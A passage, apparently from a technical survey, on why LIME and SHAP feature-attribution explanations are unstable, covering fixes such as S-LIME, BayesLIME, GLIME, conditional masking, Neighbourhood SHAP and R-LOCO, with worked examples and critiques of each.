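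On the breast-cancer case, with a maximum of 10,000 perturbations, S-LIME chose the same first four features in the same order in all 20 runs. The fifth varied between two features with similar effects. A harder case used a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 hospital measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For one patient, two ordinary LIME runs agreed on the top feature only 37 percent of the time, while S-LIME always chose the same one. However, S-LIME could use up to 100,000 perturbations and LIME used 1,000. The comparison shows, as expected, that more sampling helps, but not how much S-LIME's test adds.

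S-LIME also makes a ranking repeatable without checking that it is right. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a formula with known slopes, in which two of the features, x₁ and x₂, act through the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂). They give the expected order as x₁ before x₂, but at the test point, where x₁ is 0.51 and x₂ is 0.49, the slope is 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂, which puts x₂ first. They report perfect agreement between runs, but agreement would be perfect for either order if S-LIME returned it every time.

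S-LIME addresses only the variation between repeated runs on the same input, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It makes LIME's explanation more precise for a given kernel width and set of bins. If two neighbouring inputs fall on opposite sides of a bin edge, S-LIME will reproduce the difference between their explanations more reliably.

### Intervals around the scores

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP report a range for each score instead of a single number. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) treat the surrogate as a Bayesian regression in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*. They assume that the model's output for a perturbation equals the surrogate's prediction plus a normally distributed error, with larger errors allowed for perturbations with less weight. The regression then gives the range as a credible interval, which contains the score with a stated probability if these assumptions hold.

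One of their examples uses COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. With 100 perturbations, the intervals for several features overlapped, so it was unclear which mattered most. With 2,000, the intervals were narrower and "Female" clearly ranked first. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory rankings at the two sample sizes without warning.

The intervals also allow users to estimate the cost of a more precise explanation. After a first batch of S perturbations, the number still needed is

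$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

Here s² is the surrogate's average weighted squared error, π̄ is the average weight, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in their algebra it is the distance from the score to either end. Starting from S = 200 perturbations, with s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, a 95 percent interval of ±0.02 needs 568 more, or 768 in total. An interval of ±0.01 needs about 3,070 in total.

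Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were on average 53 percent more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. Any gain must come from the number of perturbations or the way BayesLIME selects them, rather than from the intervals, because with the same weights and perturbations the centre of each BayesLIME interval is exactly the LIME score. One selection method, focused sampling, runs the model on the perturbations whose outputs the current surrogate predicts with the least certainty. It reached a given precision up to twice as fast as random sampling.

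The main limit follows from the same paper's result that the intervals around the scores shrink to zero as the number of perturbations grows, but the surrogate's own error does not. A straight line fitted across a jump therefore has a precisely estimated slope but fits poorly. BayesLIME reports this remaining error separately, so a user who reads only the intervals will miss it.

Near a jump, where users most need the intervals to be reliable, they can be too narrow. In the one-feature step model from earlier, with a window of width 0.1, 1,000 perturbations and an input 0.3 below the jump, LIME's scores have a standard deviation of 0.038 across runs. A Bayesian regression of this kind would typically give about 0.01, because it assumes that errors are equally likely throughout the window, while in this example all the large errors occur at the far edge. In the 26 percent of runs where no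 perturbation crosses the jump, every output is 0, so the method gives a score of zero with almost no uncertainty.

### Changing which perturbations LIME draws

Adding more perturbations helps little if most of them are too far from the input to receive much weight. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, avoids this problem by building the weights into the sampling.

Suppose an image has 20 patches and the kernel width is 1, so that each greyed-out patch multiplies a perturbation's weight by 0.37. LIME greys out each patch with probability 0.5, so 1,000 of its perturbations give only as much information as about 21 equally weighted ones. GLIME can instead grey out each patch with probability 0.27 and weight every perturbation equally. In a large sample, its scores would be the same as LIME's, but its sampling error is roughly seven times smaller for the same number of model runs.

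Better sampling can't fix a kernel that is far too narrow. At LIME's default width of 0.25, the matching sampling distribution would grey out each patch with a probability of about one in nine million, so nearly every sample would be the original image. The user has to choose a broader distribution, which is itself a setting. GLIME also estimates the same kind of noise-free score as LIME, so a jump in the model still makes the scores of nearby inputs differ.

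DLIME removes the random draw. It sorts the training data into clusters in advance, finds the training case closest to the input, and fits a linear regression to all the cases in the same cluster. Since nothing is random, repeated runs always agree, and *DLIME* reports a Jaccard distance of zero for every dataset and model. LIME with a fixed random seed would get the same result, so a distance of zero isn't evidence that the explanations are good. *DLIME* reports no measure of how well its surrogates fit the models.

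DLIME's local models may fit poorly. The method used two clusters for every dataset, so a "local" explanation drew on a large share of the training data. Removing incomplete records from the hepatitis dataset left 80 patients, and 80 percent of them, or 64, formed the training set. Each cluster therefore had an average of 32 patients for estimating the effects of 20 features. *DLIME* acknowledges that small datasets may make its explanations less accurate.

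DLIME may even increase input sensitivity. Two nearly identical patients can have nearest neighbours in different clusters, and DLIME then fits their explanations to two sets of people with no members in common. The border between clusters therefore acts like the edge of a bin, though there are fewer cluster borders than bin edges. According to the S-LIME paper, DLIME also works only for people who have access to training data.

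### Choosing the kernel width automatically

Wider kernels give steadier scores but usually a worse fit. *OptiLIME* therefore takes a target level of fit from the user, measured by R², and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. The search first tries some widths at random, then uses the results to choose the next ones.

The paper's case study used a gradient-boosted model of death risk over 20 years, trained on health records of 14,407 people, and set a target R² of 0.9 for the explanations. In the explanations for two randomly chosen patients, one more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the patient aged 65 but by only 0.79 for the one aged 49. The younger patient's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the target and was less stable. Lowering the target would make the scores steadier, but the explanation would then average over more of the model and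 become less local.

The search relies on R² falling as the kernel gets wider, but the argument for this requires a differentiable function, and a gradient-boosted model has jumps. On the step model, R² rises as the window widens for any input beside the jump. At a distance of 0.3 from the jump, R² is 0.015 with a window of 0.1, 0.44 with a window of 0.3 and 0.62 with a window of 1. It never exceeds 0.64, so no width can reach a target of 0.9. With a target of 0.6, the search would settle at a window of about 0.74, where R² equals 0.6. This is the narrowest window that meets the target, although the method is meant to find the widest.

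OptiLIME also leaves the noise at any given kernel width unchanged, as Zhou and colleagues point out. It replaces the kernel width with a setting that is easier to understand, the target R². Two users who pick different targets will still get different explanations of the same prediction.

### Exact SHAP scores for trees

If the model is a tree or a sum of trees, SHAP can avoid rerun variance by computing its values exactly. The `shap` package does this with an algorithm called TreeSHAP. With a fixed reference customer, TreeSHAP goes through the leaves of the tree, where the predictions are stored, instead of through all the subsets of features.

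For each leaf, the calculation checks the conditions on the path that leads there. If only the applicant meets the conditions on a feature, a masked copy can reach the leaf only when SHAP keeps that feature. If only the reference customer meets them, SHAP has to mask it. If neither does, no copy can reach the leaf, and if both do, the feature makes no difference. Suppose a copy must keep a features and mask b others to reach a leaf with output w. Each feature that it must keep then gains the first amount below, and each feature that it must mask loses the second:

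$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

Applied to the bank's tree, this gives the following contributions to the two applicants' income and balance scores.

| Leaf | Risk | First applicant: income, balance | Second applicant: income, balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance 10,000 or more, income below 50,200 | 0.9 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0, 0 |
| Balance 10,000 or more, income 50,200 or more | 0.2 | −0.10, −0.10 | 0, −0.20 |
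| Balance below 10,000, income below 55,000 | 0.9 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Balance below 10,000, income 55,000 or more | 0.6 | −0.30, 0.30 | −0.30, 0.30 |
| Total | | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.55 |

The totals match the scores found earlier from the four subsets. The first two leaves contribute different amounts for the two applicants because their incomes lie on either side of $50,200. Exact computation therefore removes the noise but leaves the scores just as sensitive to the input.

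With 100 reference customers, the bank repeats the calculation for each one and averages the results. If it draws new reference customers at random for each explanation, the averages again vary between runs, even though every individual calculation is exact.

### Binning a feature while the model stays fixed

Some settings belong to data preparation rather than to the explanation method. Patel (2026) tested one of them in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. He trained a random forest of 200 trees on census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and then kept it fixed. He replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. He used three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, the forest received 29.2 as the age of everyone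 younger than 41.3.

Patel explained the same 120 predictions with KernelSHAP and LIME under every version. He switched off LIME's own binning, which would have put ages into bands even in the original version. He also ran each method repeatedly on the original ages with different random seeds, to measure how much the age score changed with the seed alone. The table shows the median change caused by the bands divided by the median change between reruns.

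| Age bands | Change in SHAP's age score, relative to reruns | Change in LIME's age score, relative to reruns | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

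SHAP's response was larger than its own noise every time, while LIME's was clearly larger only with the widest bands. The two methods' scores have different units, so Patel also expressed the age score as a share of all the scores' total size. On that scale, SHAP's change was 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's, but LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP between reruns. Sampling noise therefore seems to be a problem mainly for LIME here. KernelSHAP used 1,500 of the 4,096 possible subsets, and using all of them would have eliminated its noise.

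The usual checks would not have revealed these changes, because the forest's accuracy barely changed and the ranking of features stayed almost the same. Yet with the three equal-width bands, 94 percent of people had an unusually large change in SHAP's age score without any change in their predicted class. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, which is another reason not to rely on R² to detect unstable explanations. The figures come from one dataset, one feature and one model, so the exact ratios may not hold in other cases.

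Patel offers three possible reasons for the difference between the methods and says that his experiment cannot separate them:

- SHAP scores must add up to the prediction minus a constant, so a change in the prediction has to appear somewhere in the scores. LIME's surrogate can absorb it in the intercept, which is not part of the explanation.
- LIME fits a straight line across several age bands at once. The bands turn a gradual effect of age into a staircase, but a line through the staircase has nearly the same slope as before.
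- LIME's noise may hide a real change of similar size.

The third reason looks weak. Within each run, Patel used the same perturbations for the original and the banded version, so much of the sampling error cancels when he subtracts one explanation from the other. The remaining error would tend to make LIME's measured change larger. Sampling error can hide the change from a user who compares two ordinary runs, but it doesn't explain why the change was so small in Patel's comparison.

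The first reason has some support. Across people, the change in SHAP's age score correlated with the change in the predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76, depending on the bands. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.1. Patel also proves that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same explanation for the forest behind the age bands as for the original forest with ages banded in both the input and the background data. When the bands turn a 40-year-old into a 29-year-old, the forest predicts for a 29-year-old, and SHAP explains that prediction.

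## The view that the methods question the model on unrealistic inputs

More samples give a more precise average of the model's outputs on masked inputs, but those inputs may not resemble any real case. When SHAP keeps one feature and draws another from the background data, it can combine values that never occur together. Training does not determine what a model should output for such combinations, so its outputs for them are partly accidental. On this view, explanations are unstable because they depend on those outputs.

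### Masking outside the data

The bank's tree has a step at an income of 50,200 dollars for customers with at least 10,000 in the account, and this step gave the two applicants different explanations. Suppose no customer with that balance earns between 45,400 and 55,000 dollars. Tree-building software commonly puts a threshold halfway between the nearest observed values, which is 50,200 here, but any threshold in the gap would fit the data equally well. Both applicants' explanations would give 0.50 to income and 0.20 to balance if the threshold were 52,000, and 0.15 and 0.55 if it were 49,000. Their explanations differ only because of an arbitrary choice of threshold in a region without customers.

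Conditional masking removes this difference because it draws replacement balances only from customers with similar incomes. Under our assumption, everyone who earns about 50,000 dollars has less than 10,000 in the account, so the value for "income only" is 0.9 for both applicants. If the average risk is 0.5 among all customers and 0.8 among those with 4,000 in the account, both applicants score 0.25 for income and 0.15 for balance. If the bank has customers in the gap, and their risk really falls at 50,200, the step is a real pattern and this diagnosis doesn't apply, but nobody can tell from the scores alone whether that is the case.

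Smooth models can have the same problem. Suppose two standardised features are always equal in the training data, like one income recorded in two currencies. The models f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) then give the same output for every real case. For the input (1, 1), the marginal masking scores are 1 and 0 for f, but 11 and −10 for g. Between neighbouring real inputs, g's scores change about 10.5 times as fast as the inputs, although its output changes no faster than f's. Most training methods penalise large coefficients, so a model as extreme as g is unlikely, but it can't be ruled out from the training data alone. Sarpong and Commey report a related objection from researchers in risk management, who argue that marginal masking gives highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

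Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features whose values form a ring. Every background point lies on the ring, but many of the masked inputs fall inside or outside it. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell real rows from masked copies on four public datasets. The classifiers did significantly worse when the replacement values came from rows close to the input, which suggests that ordinary masking produces recognisably unrealistic inputs. The experiment doesn't show how erratically the explained models behave on these inputs, and the paper describes erratic behaviour only as a possibility.

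### Models that agree on every realistic input

If a bank retrains its model every year, a customer whose data and predicted risk stay the same can still receive a different explanation. Lin and his co-authors study this kind of change by comparing two models on one input. Their theorem says that the lists of SHAP scores for two models f and g can differ by at most

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(g,x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;\max|f-g|$$

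The maximum covers only realistic inputs for exact conditional masking, but it covers all inputs, including combinations that never occur, for baseline and marginal masking. If two models with four features never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic inputs, their conditional scores can be at most 0.04 apart, but there is no such limit on their marginal scores.

How much the marginal scores can differ depends on how often masking leaves the data. Let ε be the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs, Q the probability that a masked copy is realistic, and B a bound on the size of the outputs. Lin and colleagues prove that the two models' values for a subset S differ by at most

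$$\varepsilon Q+2B(1-Q)$$

With ε = 0.01, B = 1 and 30 percent of the copies unrealistic, this limit is 0.607. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit for a classifier is 0.307, which is still 31 times the difference on realistic inputs.

One experiment with two identical features compared logistic regressions with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), which make the same prediction for every realistic input. Across 100 inputs, the two models' conditional SHAP scores were almost identical, while their baseline and marginal scores could differ greatly. The log-odds, which are linear in the features, show why. If the first two features both equal 1 and average 0, marginal masking gives them scores of 5 and 0 for one model and 0 and 5 for the other, while conditional masking gives each feature 2.5 in both models. The advantage of conditional masking shrank as the correlation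 between the two features was weakened, because the models then disagreed on more realistic inputs.

Someone can also exploit the gap between realistic and masked inputs to conceal which features a model relies on.

Lin and colleagues suggest that explanations should stay similar after minor changes to a model, such as accurate distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one. For marginal masking, this expectation is safe only if the copy is also accurate on unrealistic inputs, which people who train such copies don't usually check. But some changes should alter the explanations. When the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the scores from SHAP, LIME and similar methods eventually had almost no correlation with the original scores. On the wine data, the scores from two gradient-based methods still had correlations of around 0.5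 with the original scores when the whole network was random.

### The price of conditional masking

Conditional masking protects against differences between models outside the data, but it can make scores more sensitive to the input. The Lipschitz constant in the bound therefore rises from L to L + 2BM. If SHAP keeps an applicant's income and that income changes slightly, the replacement balances come from a slightly different group of customers. This adds at most 2B times the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. M is the maximum increase in this distance per unit of change in the kept features.

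For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues derive a formula for M. With two standardised features and a positive correlation ρ, it becomes

$$M=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\rho}-\frac{1}{1+\rho}}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho^2)}}$$

This is 0 for independent features and infinite at ρ = 1. In their experiments, conditional scores changed faster than marginal ones, and faster still as the correlation rose. But at ρ = 1 the changes were moderate, even though the bound was infinite. They attribute this to an inequality in their proof that overestimates the total variation distance. But the exact distance would also make M infinite, because at ρ = 1 each income goes with exactly one balance, so the distributions for two different incomes never overlap, however close the incomes are.

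The total variation distance does not measure how far the replacement values move, but a smooth model's output changes little when they move only slightly. In the Gaussian case, raising the kept feature by h shifts every replacement value by ρh. Each masked copy therefore moves h√(1 + ρ²), so the Lipschitz constant of v(S) is at most L√(1 + ρ²). This bound is largest, at about 1.41L, when the features are perfectly correlated. The table compares the two bounds for L = 0.2 and B = 1.

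| Correlation | M | L + 2BM | L√(1 + ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 3.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 10.17 | 0.28 |

For a smooth model and Gaussian data, conditional masking therefore adds much less instability than the 2BM term suggests. It can add more when the data form separate clusters, because a small change in income could then move an applicant from a group with low balances to one with high balances.

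Conditional masking can also make scores sensitive to small input changes when the model has jumps. Take a model that outputs 1 when x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, with a correlation of 0.99 between x₁ and x₂. When SHAP keeps only x₁ under conditional masking, the value is the probability that x₂ is positive given x₁. As x₁ rises from −0.1 to 0.1, with x₂ fixed, this probability rises from 0.24 to 0.76 and the score for x₁ rises from −0.13 to 0.13. Marginal masking always gives x₁ a score of zero, because the model ignores it.

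All of this assumes that the conditional averages are exact, but in practice they are hard to estimate. One could average the model's predictions over the rows that match the input on the kept features. But if every income and every balance in the data is unique, the only row that matches an applicant is her own. Every value except v(∅) then equals her prediction, and all her features get the same score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) lists several alternatives, such as assuming a normal distribution, counting similar rows as matches, or training a neural network to generate replacement values. Each requires choosing another model with its own settings and errors, so conditional masking makes the explanation sensitive to more settings.

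Conditional masking can also make scores vary more between reruns. Chen and his co-authors explained the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), estimating the scores from a random sample of subsets. With independent features, every estimate gave exactly 1, 2 and 3, because a feature in a linear model contributes the same amount whichever features SHAP has already added. If x₂ and x₃ are correlated, x₃ contributes less if SHAP has already added x₂, so the estimate depends on which subsets are sampled. The estimates converged more slowly as the correlation rose. The exact scores for x₂ and x₃ also move closer together, from 2 and 3 with no correlation to 2.45 and 2.55 with a correlation of 0.9.

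### Credit for features that the model ignores

Defenders of marginal masking object that conditional masking answers a different question. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two features that are always both 0 or both 1, each half the time. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. At the input (1, 1), the two forms of masking give these values:

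| Features kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal masking gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0, while conditional masking gives each feature 1/4. The conditional value for "x₂ only" is 1 because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, even though changing x₂ never changes the output.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income may affect her balance, or both may depend on her job, but the model's output depends only on the numbers it receives. To find the effect of one number, we can set it to a chosen value and leave the others as they usually are. Marginal masking does this without requiring knowledge of how income and balance are related. Janzing and colleagues therefore reject the original definition of SHAP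 and consider its usual approximation correct. They discourage people from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of conditional averages.

A model's behaviour on unusual combinations of feature values can matter, for example to an engineer looking for faults, but that doesn't make marginal scores steadier. The scores of 11 and −10 that marginal masking gave for model g describe its formula accurately, even though the difference between g and f will never show up for a real customer.

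Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional masking depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. Using health records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four measurements, which did not include body mass index (BMI). Marginal masking gave BMI a score of zero. Conditional masking gave it a nonzero score, because BMI is correlated with features such as waist circumference, and the other features' scores fell. An analyst can therefore change every score by adding an unused feature to the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a nonzero score for an excluded feature such as ethnicity could help reveal that the model relies on substitutes for it.

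One experiment meant to show when marginal masking is better used a logistic regression trained on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, the features were ranked by score, and up to ten of them were then set to their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this result follows from the design of the test, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average while leaving the others alone. Real applicants may not be able to change one feature alone, because someone who earns more will usually save more too.

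Their example in favour of conditional masking uses gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a LASSO regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. However, marginal scores also reflected the correlations better when the regression spread its coefficients over correlated genes. The choice of model can therefore provide some of the benefit of conditional masking.

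### Neighbourhood SHAP

Neighbourhood SHAP, in which Ghalebikesabi and her co-authors keep marginal masking but give more weight to background rows close to the input, is a compromise. For a subset S, the value is

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,r_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,r_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here rᵢ holds the replacement values from row i, and D measures how far they are from the input's own values for the masked features. With a very large σ, every row counts equally and the result is ordinary SHAP. With a small σ, masking changes the input only slightly, so a masked copy of a realistic input usually remains realistic. In the ring example, a σ of 0.1 kept the copies on the ring.

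In an example where the model's output jumps from −x₂² to 2x₂² at x₁ = 0, Neighbourhood SHAP, unlike ordinary SHAP, gives x₁ a smaller score when the input is farther from the jump. The table shows the exact scores for x₁ when x₂ = 2 and σ = 0.5.

| x₁ | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −3.75 | −4.31 |
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.04 |

Neighbourhood SHAP's score no longer depends on a distant jump, but it changes more across the jump itself than SHAP's score does. It also changes quickly between 0.1 and 0.5, where SHAP's score is constant. In this case, Neighbourhood SHAP therefore concentrates input sensitivity near the jump rather than removing it.

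Neighbourhood SHAP's scores can also have the opposite sign from SHAP's. In data on daily bicycle rentals, the researchers explained a prediction for a hot day with a normalised temperature of 0.82, compared with a median of 0.50. SHAP gave temperature a positive score, and Neighbourhood SHAP with a small σ gave it a negative one. Temperature and rentals had a correlation of 0.47 across all days, but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this temperature. In the Boston housing data, the score for the share of lower-status residents changed from negative to positive, and the correlation was −0.76 overall but 0.15 locally. Both sign changes are plausible, but the local correlations are weak and each case is a single randomly chosen input. The two scores also measure different things, because SHAP compares the hot day with an average day and Neighbourhood SHAP compares it with other hot days.

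A second test measured how well the scores predicted the model's output on masked copies of the input. For copies near the input, scores computed with a small σ predicted the output significantly better than scores computed with a large σ. The improvement was greater in datasets with fewer features, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of measuring meaningful distances in high dimensions.

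As σ shrinks, all the scores tend to zero because the replacement values approach the input's own. Both loan applicants would then get zeros, as they would from LIME with a narrow window. The sampling error also grows, since fewer background rows count. Suppose the bank has 1,000 background rows with independent standard normal features, the input is exactly average, and σ = 0.5. If SHAP masks five features, the weighted rows carry about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. If it masks ten, the nearest row largely determines the result, so a small change in the input can alter the explanation by making a different row the nearest. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest adapting σ to the data's density and plotting the scores over a range of σ values, which requires no extra model runs.

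The researchers also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary SHAP scores of neighbouring inputs. This makes the scores steadier, and their Lipschitz bound falls as the neighbourhood grows, but it doesn't make the masked inputs more realistic. For one 42-year-old in census data, SHAP gave age a positive score and education a negative one, but averaging over similar people reversed both signs. The researchers treat this as a sign of local instability and accept that the smoothed scores may misdescribe the model at that input.

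### One explanation for each region

Masked inputs can be realistic but still irrelevant to the case being explained. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) show this in *Regional Explanations* with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that every combination is realistic. Their model outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative and x₃ + x₄ when it is positive.

For an input with a negative x₆, the model uses only x₁ and x₂. But SHAP adds x₃ before x₆ in half of the orderings. Half of the background values for x₆ are positive, so x₃ affects half of the masked copies in those orderings. The score for x₃ is therefore x₃/4, while the score for x₁ is 3x₁/4. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.8, the scores are 0.15 for x₁ and 0.20 for x₃, so a feature the model did not use ranks above one it used. If x₆ becomes positive, the factors of 1/4 and 3/4 swap.

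Amoukou and Brunel prove a general formula for models made of linear pieces on rectangular regions. They call the features that wrongly receive credit irrelevant, which is too strong, because x₃ is irrelevant only in the region where the input lies. With independent features, SHAP still gives zero credit to any feature that the model ignores everywhere.

Their alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), gives the same explanation to a whole region of similar cases. It works in four steps.

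1. For each feature, it builds a predictor without that feature and records how much worse the prediction becomes for every case in the data.
2. It groups cases for which the same features matter by similar amounts.
3. It assigns a new input to the group whose members are closest to it.
4. It reports the average loss of accuracy for each feature in that group.

R-LOCO needs only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so it never runs the original model on an artificial combination. In 50 runs on three artificial models, Amoukou and Brunel measured how many of the features active at an input appeared at the top of its ranking, leaving out the features that define the regions. The global version in the table uses one set of scores for all inputs.

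| Model | R-LOCO | Global version | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in each region | 97% | 50% | 41% | 53% |
| Curved in each region | 86% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| With interactions | 67% | 50% | 44% | 44% |

The SHAP figure for the linear model looks too low. Exact SHAP scores would be three quarters of the value of each active feature and one quarter of the value of each inactive one. Ranking features by the absolute size of these scores should find about 80 percent of the active features. Ranking by signed scores, which puts large negative scores last, would find about 47 percent, so the published figure may partly reflect how the features were ranked. R-LOCO would still do better, but by a smaller margin.

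R-LOCO gives every input in a region the same scores, so it has no input sensitivity within a region. At a border between regions, all the scores can change at once, as they do at the edge of a LIME bin. The method also loses information about individual cases. In the linear model, every input with a negative x₆ gets a score of 1/3 for x₁, even if its x₁ is 0, the average value, and the feature therefore makes no difference.

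Smaller regions are more specific but leave fewer cases to average. In the same model, the standard error of the score for x₁ rises from 0.015 with 400 cases in the region to 0.06 with 25. Regions that are too large combine cases where the model behaves differently. If a tenth of a group comes from the other side of x₆ = 0, the unused x₃ gets a score of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for x₁. Using between 2 and 20 groups made little difference for the linear model, and Amoukou and Brunel report that extra groups did little harm as long as each contained enough cases.

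R-LOCO also measures how much a feature matters but not the direction of its effect. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive or zero and −x₂ when it is negative. The effect of x₂ reverses at x₁ = 0, but leaving x₂ out reduces accuracy equally on both sides, so the method can't distinguish the two regions. They suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to the information used for grouping.

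Correlated features cause a more serious problem. If a table contains the same income in two currencies, a predictor can lose either column without becoming less accurate, so R-LOCO gives both a score of zero. The three artificial models had only independent features, so they could not reveal this. Amoukou and Brunel also tested gradient-boosted trees on two real datasets, Diabetes and California. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO did best on Diabetes. On California, it was best at identifying the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better for the rest. Setting features to zero can itself create unrealistic inputs, so this test doesn't show which method best describes the model on real cases.

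## The view that a single-point explanation cannot describe an irregular model

Suppose the bank computes its SHAP scores exactly, settles on one set of background data and masks features only with realistic values. The first applicant's scores then describe the model correctly at her income and balance, but an irregular model could still behave quite differently for someone who earns ten dollars more. On this view, explanations are unstable because the scores at one input carry almost no information about the model anywhere else. Better sampling and masking can't change that unless the model itself is simple.

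Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that if a model has useful explanations for every input, it must be simple. They prove this for several explanation methods, using a specific definition of "useful".

### When an explanation is informative

If the bank explains a predicted risk of 0.9 by repeating that the risk is 0.9, the explanation is accurate, but the applicant learns nothing new. Günther and colleagues therefore ask how far an explanation narrows down the models that the bank could be using.

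The definition of an informative explanation starts with a set F of possible models, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. Once the applicant knows her prediction, only the models that agree with it remain. Once she also has the explanation, only the models that would produce both the same prediction and the same explanation remain. The explanation is informative if the set left after the explanation is less complex than the set left after the prediction alone, so ruling out a few odd models isn't enough.

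Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. We draw n inputs from the data, give each a label of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and look for the model in the set that fits these labels best:

$$R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ, and the expectation averages over inputs and labels. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of models that can fit every labelling has a complexity of 1. A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because random labels match its outputs as often as they differ.

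For example, suppose an applicant knows the model's output at x = 0 and knows that the model is a straight line in one feature with a slope between −1 and 1. With n = 1 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the complexity is 0.5, because the line can tilt towards either label. Once she learns the slope, only one line remains and the complexity drops to 0, so the slope is informative.

### How tiny wiggles make a gradient uninformative

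Suppose the model only has to stay very close to a straight line. The function 3x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from 3x by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is 13. If we subtract the sine term instead of adding it, the slope at zero is −7. The two functions never differ by more than 0.002, yet their slopes at zero have opposite signs.

Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at an explained input x₀ is not informative about models of this kind.

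1. Draw n inputs and label them at random. Among the models with the correct prediction at x₀, take the one that fits the labels best.
2. With probability 1, none of the n inputs is exactly x₀, so there is a small gap around x₀ with no sampled inputs in it.
3. Inside this gap, bend the model so that its gradient at x₀ matches the reported one. The bend can be as narrow as necessary. Changing the slope by 20 with a bend that reaches 0.0001 to either side moves the output by less than 0.0006.
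4. The bent model now agrees with both the prediction and the explanation, and it fits the random labels exactly as well as before.

Since this works for every draw, knowing the gradient doesn't reduce the complexity. The same proof works for the set of all differentiable functions. It also works when we explain any finite number of inputs, because we can change the model separately around each one.

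Wiggles affect LIME less than the raw gradient because LIME averages over a window. With a window of width 0.1, C-LIME's noise-free score is almost exactly 3 for both functions above. More generally, a deviation of at most ε from a straight line can shift this score by at most 0.8ε/s, which is 0.008 here. LIME's score would therefore be quite close to the overall slope of a wiggly line. Günther and colleagues expect their results to extend to smoothed gradients only when the smoothing is very local.

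But a wide window doesn't help if the model could be any differentiable function. Such a model can fit every random label with spikes so narrow that they barely change LIME's average, and a slight adjustment elsewhere can cancel that change.

### What SHAP scores leave open

Unlike a gradient, SHAP runs the model far from the input, but the first applicant's scores still depend on only four predictions, one for each way of combining her income and balance with the reference customer's. Someone with an income of 50,010 dollars and a balance of 4,010 dollars matches none of these combinations, so the bank's tree could assign that person any risk without changing the first applicant's scores.

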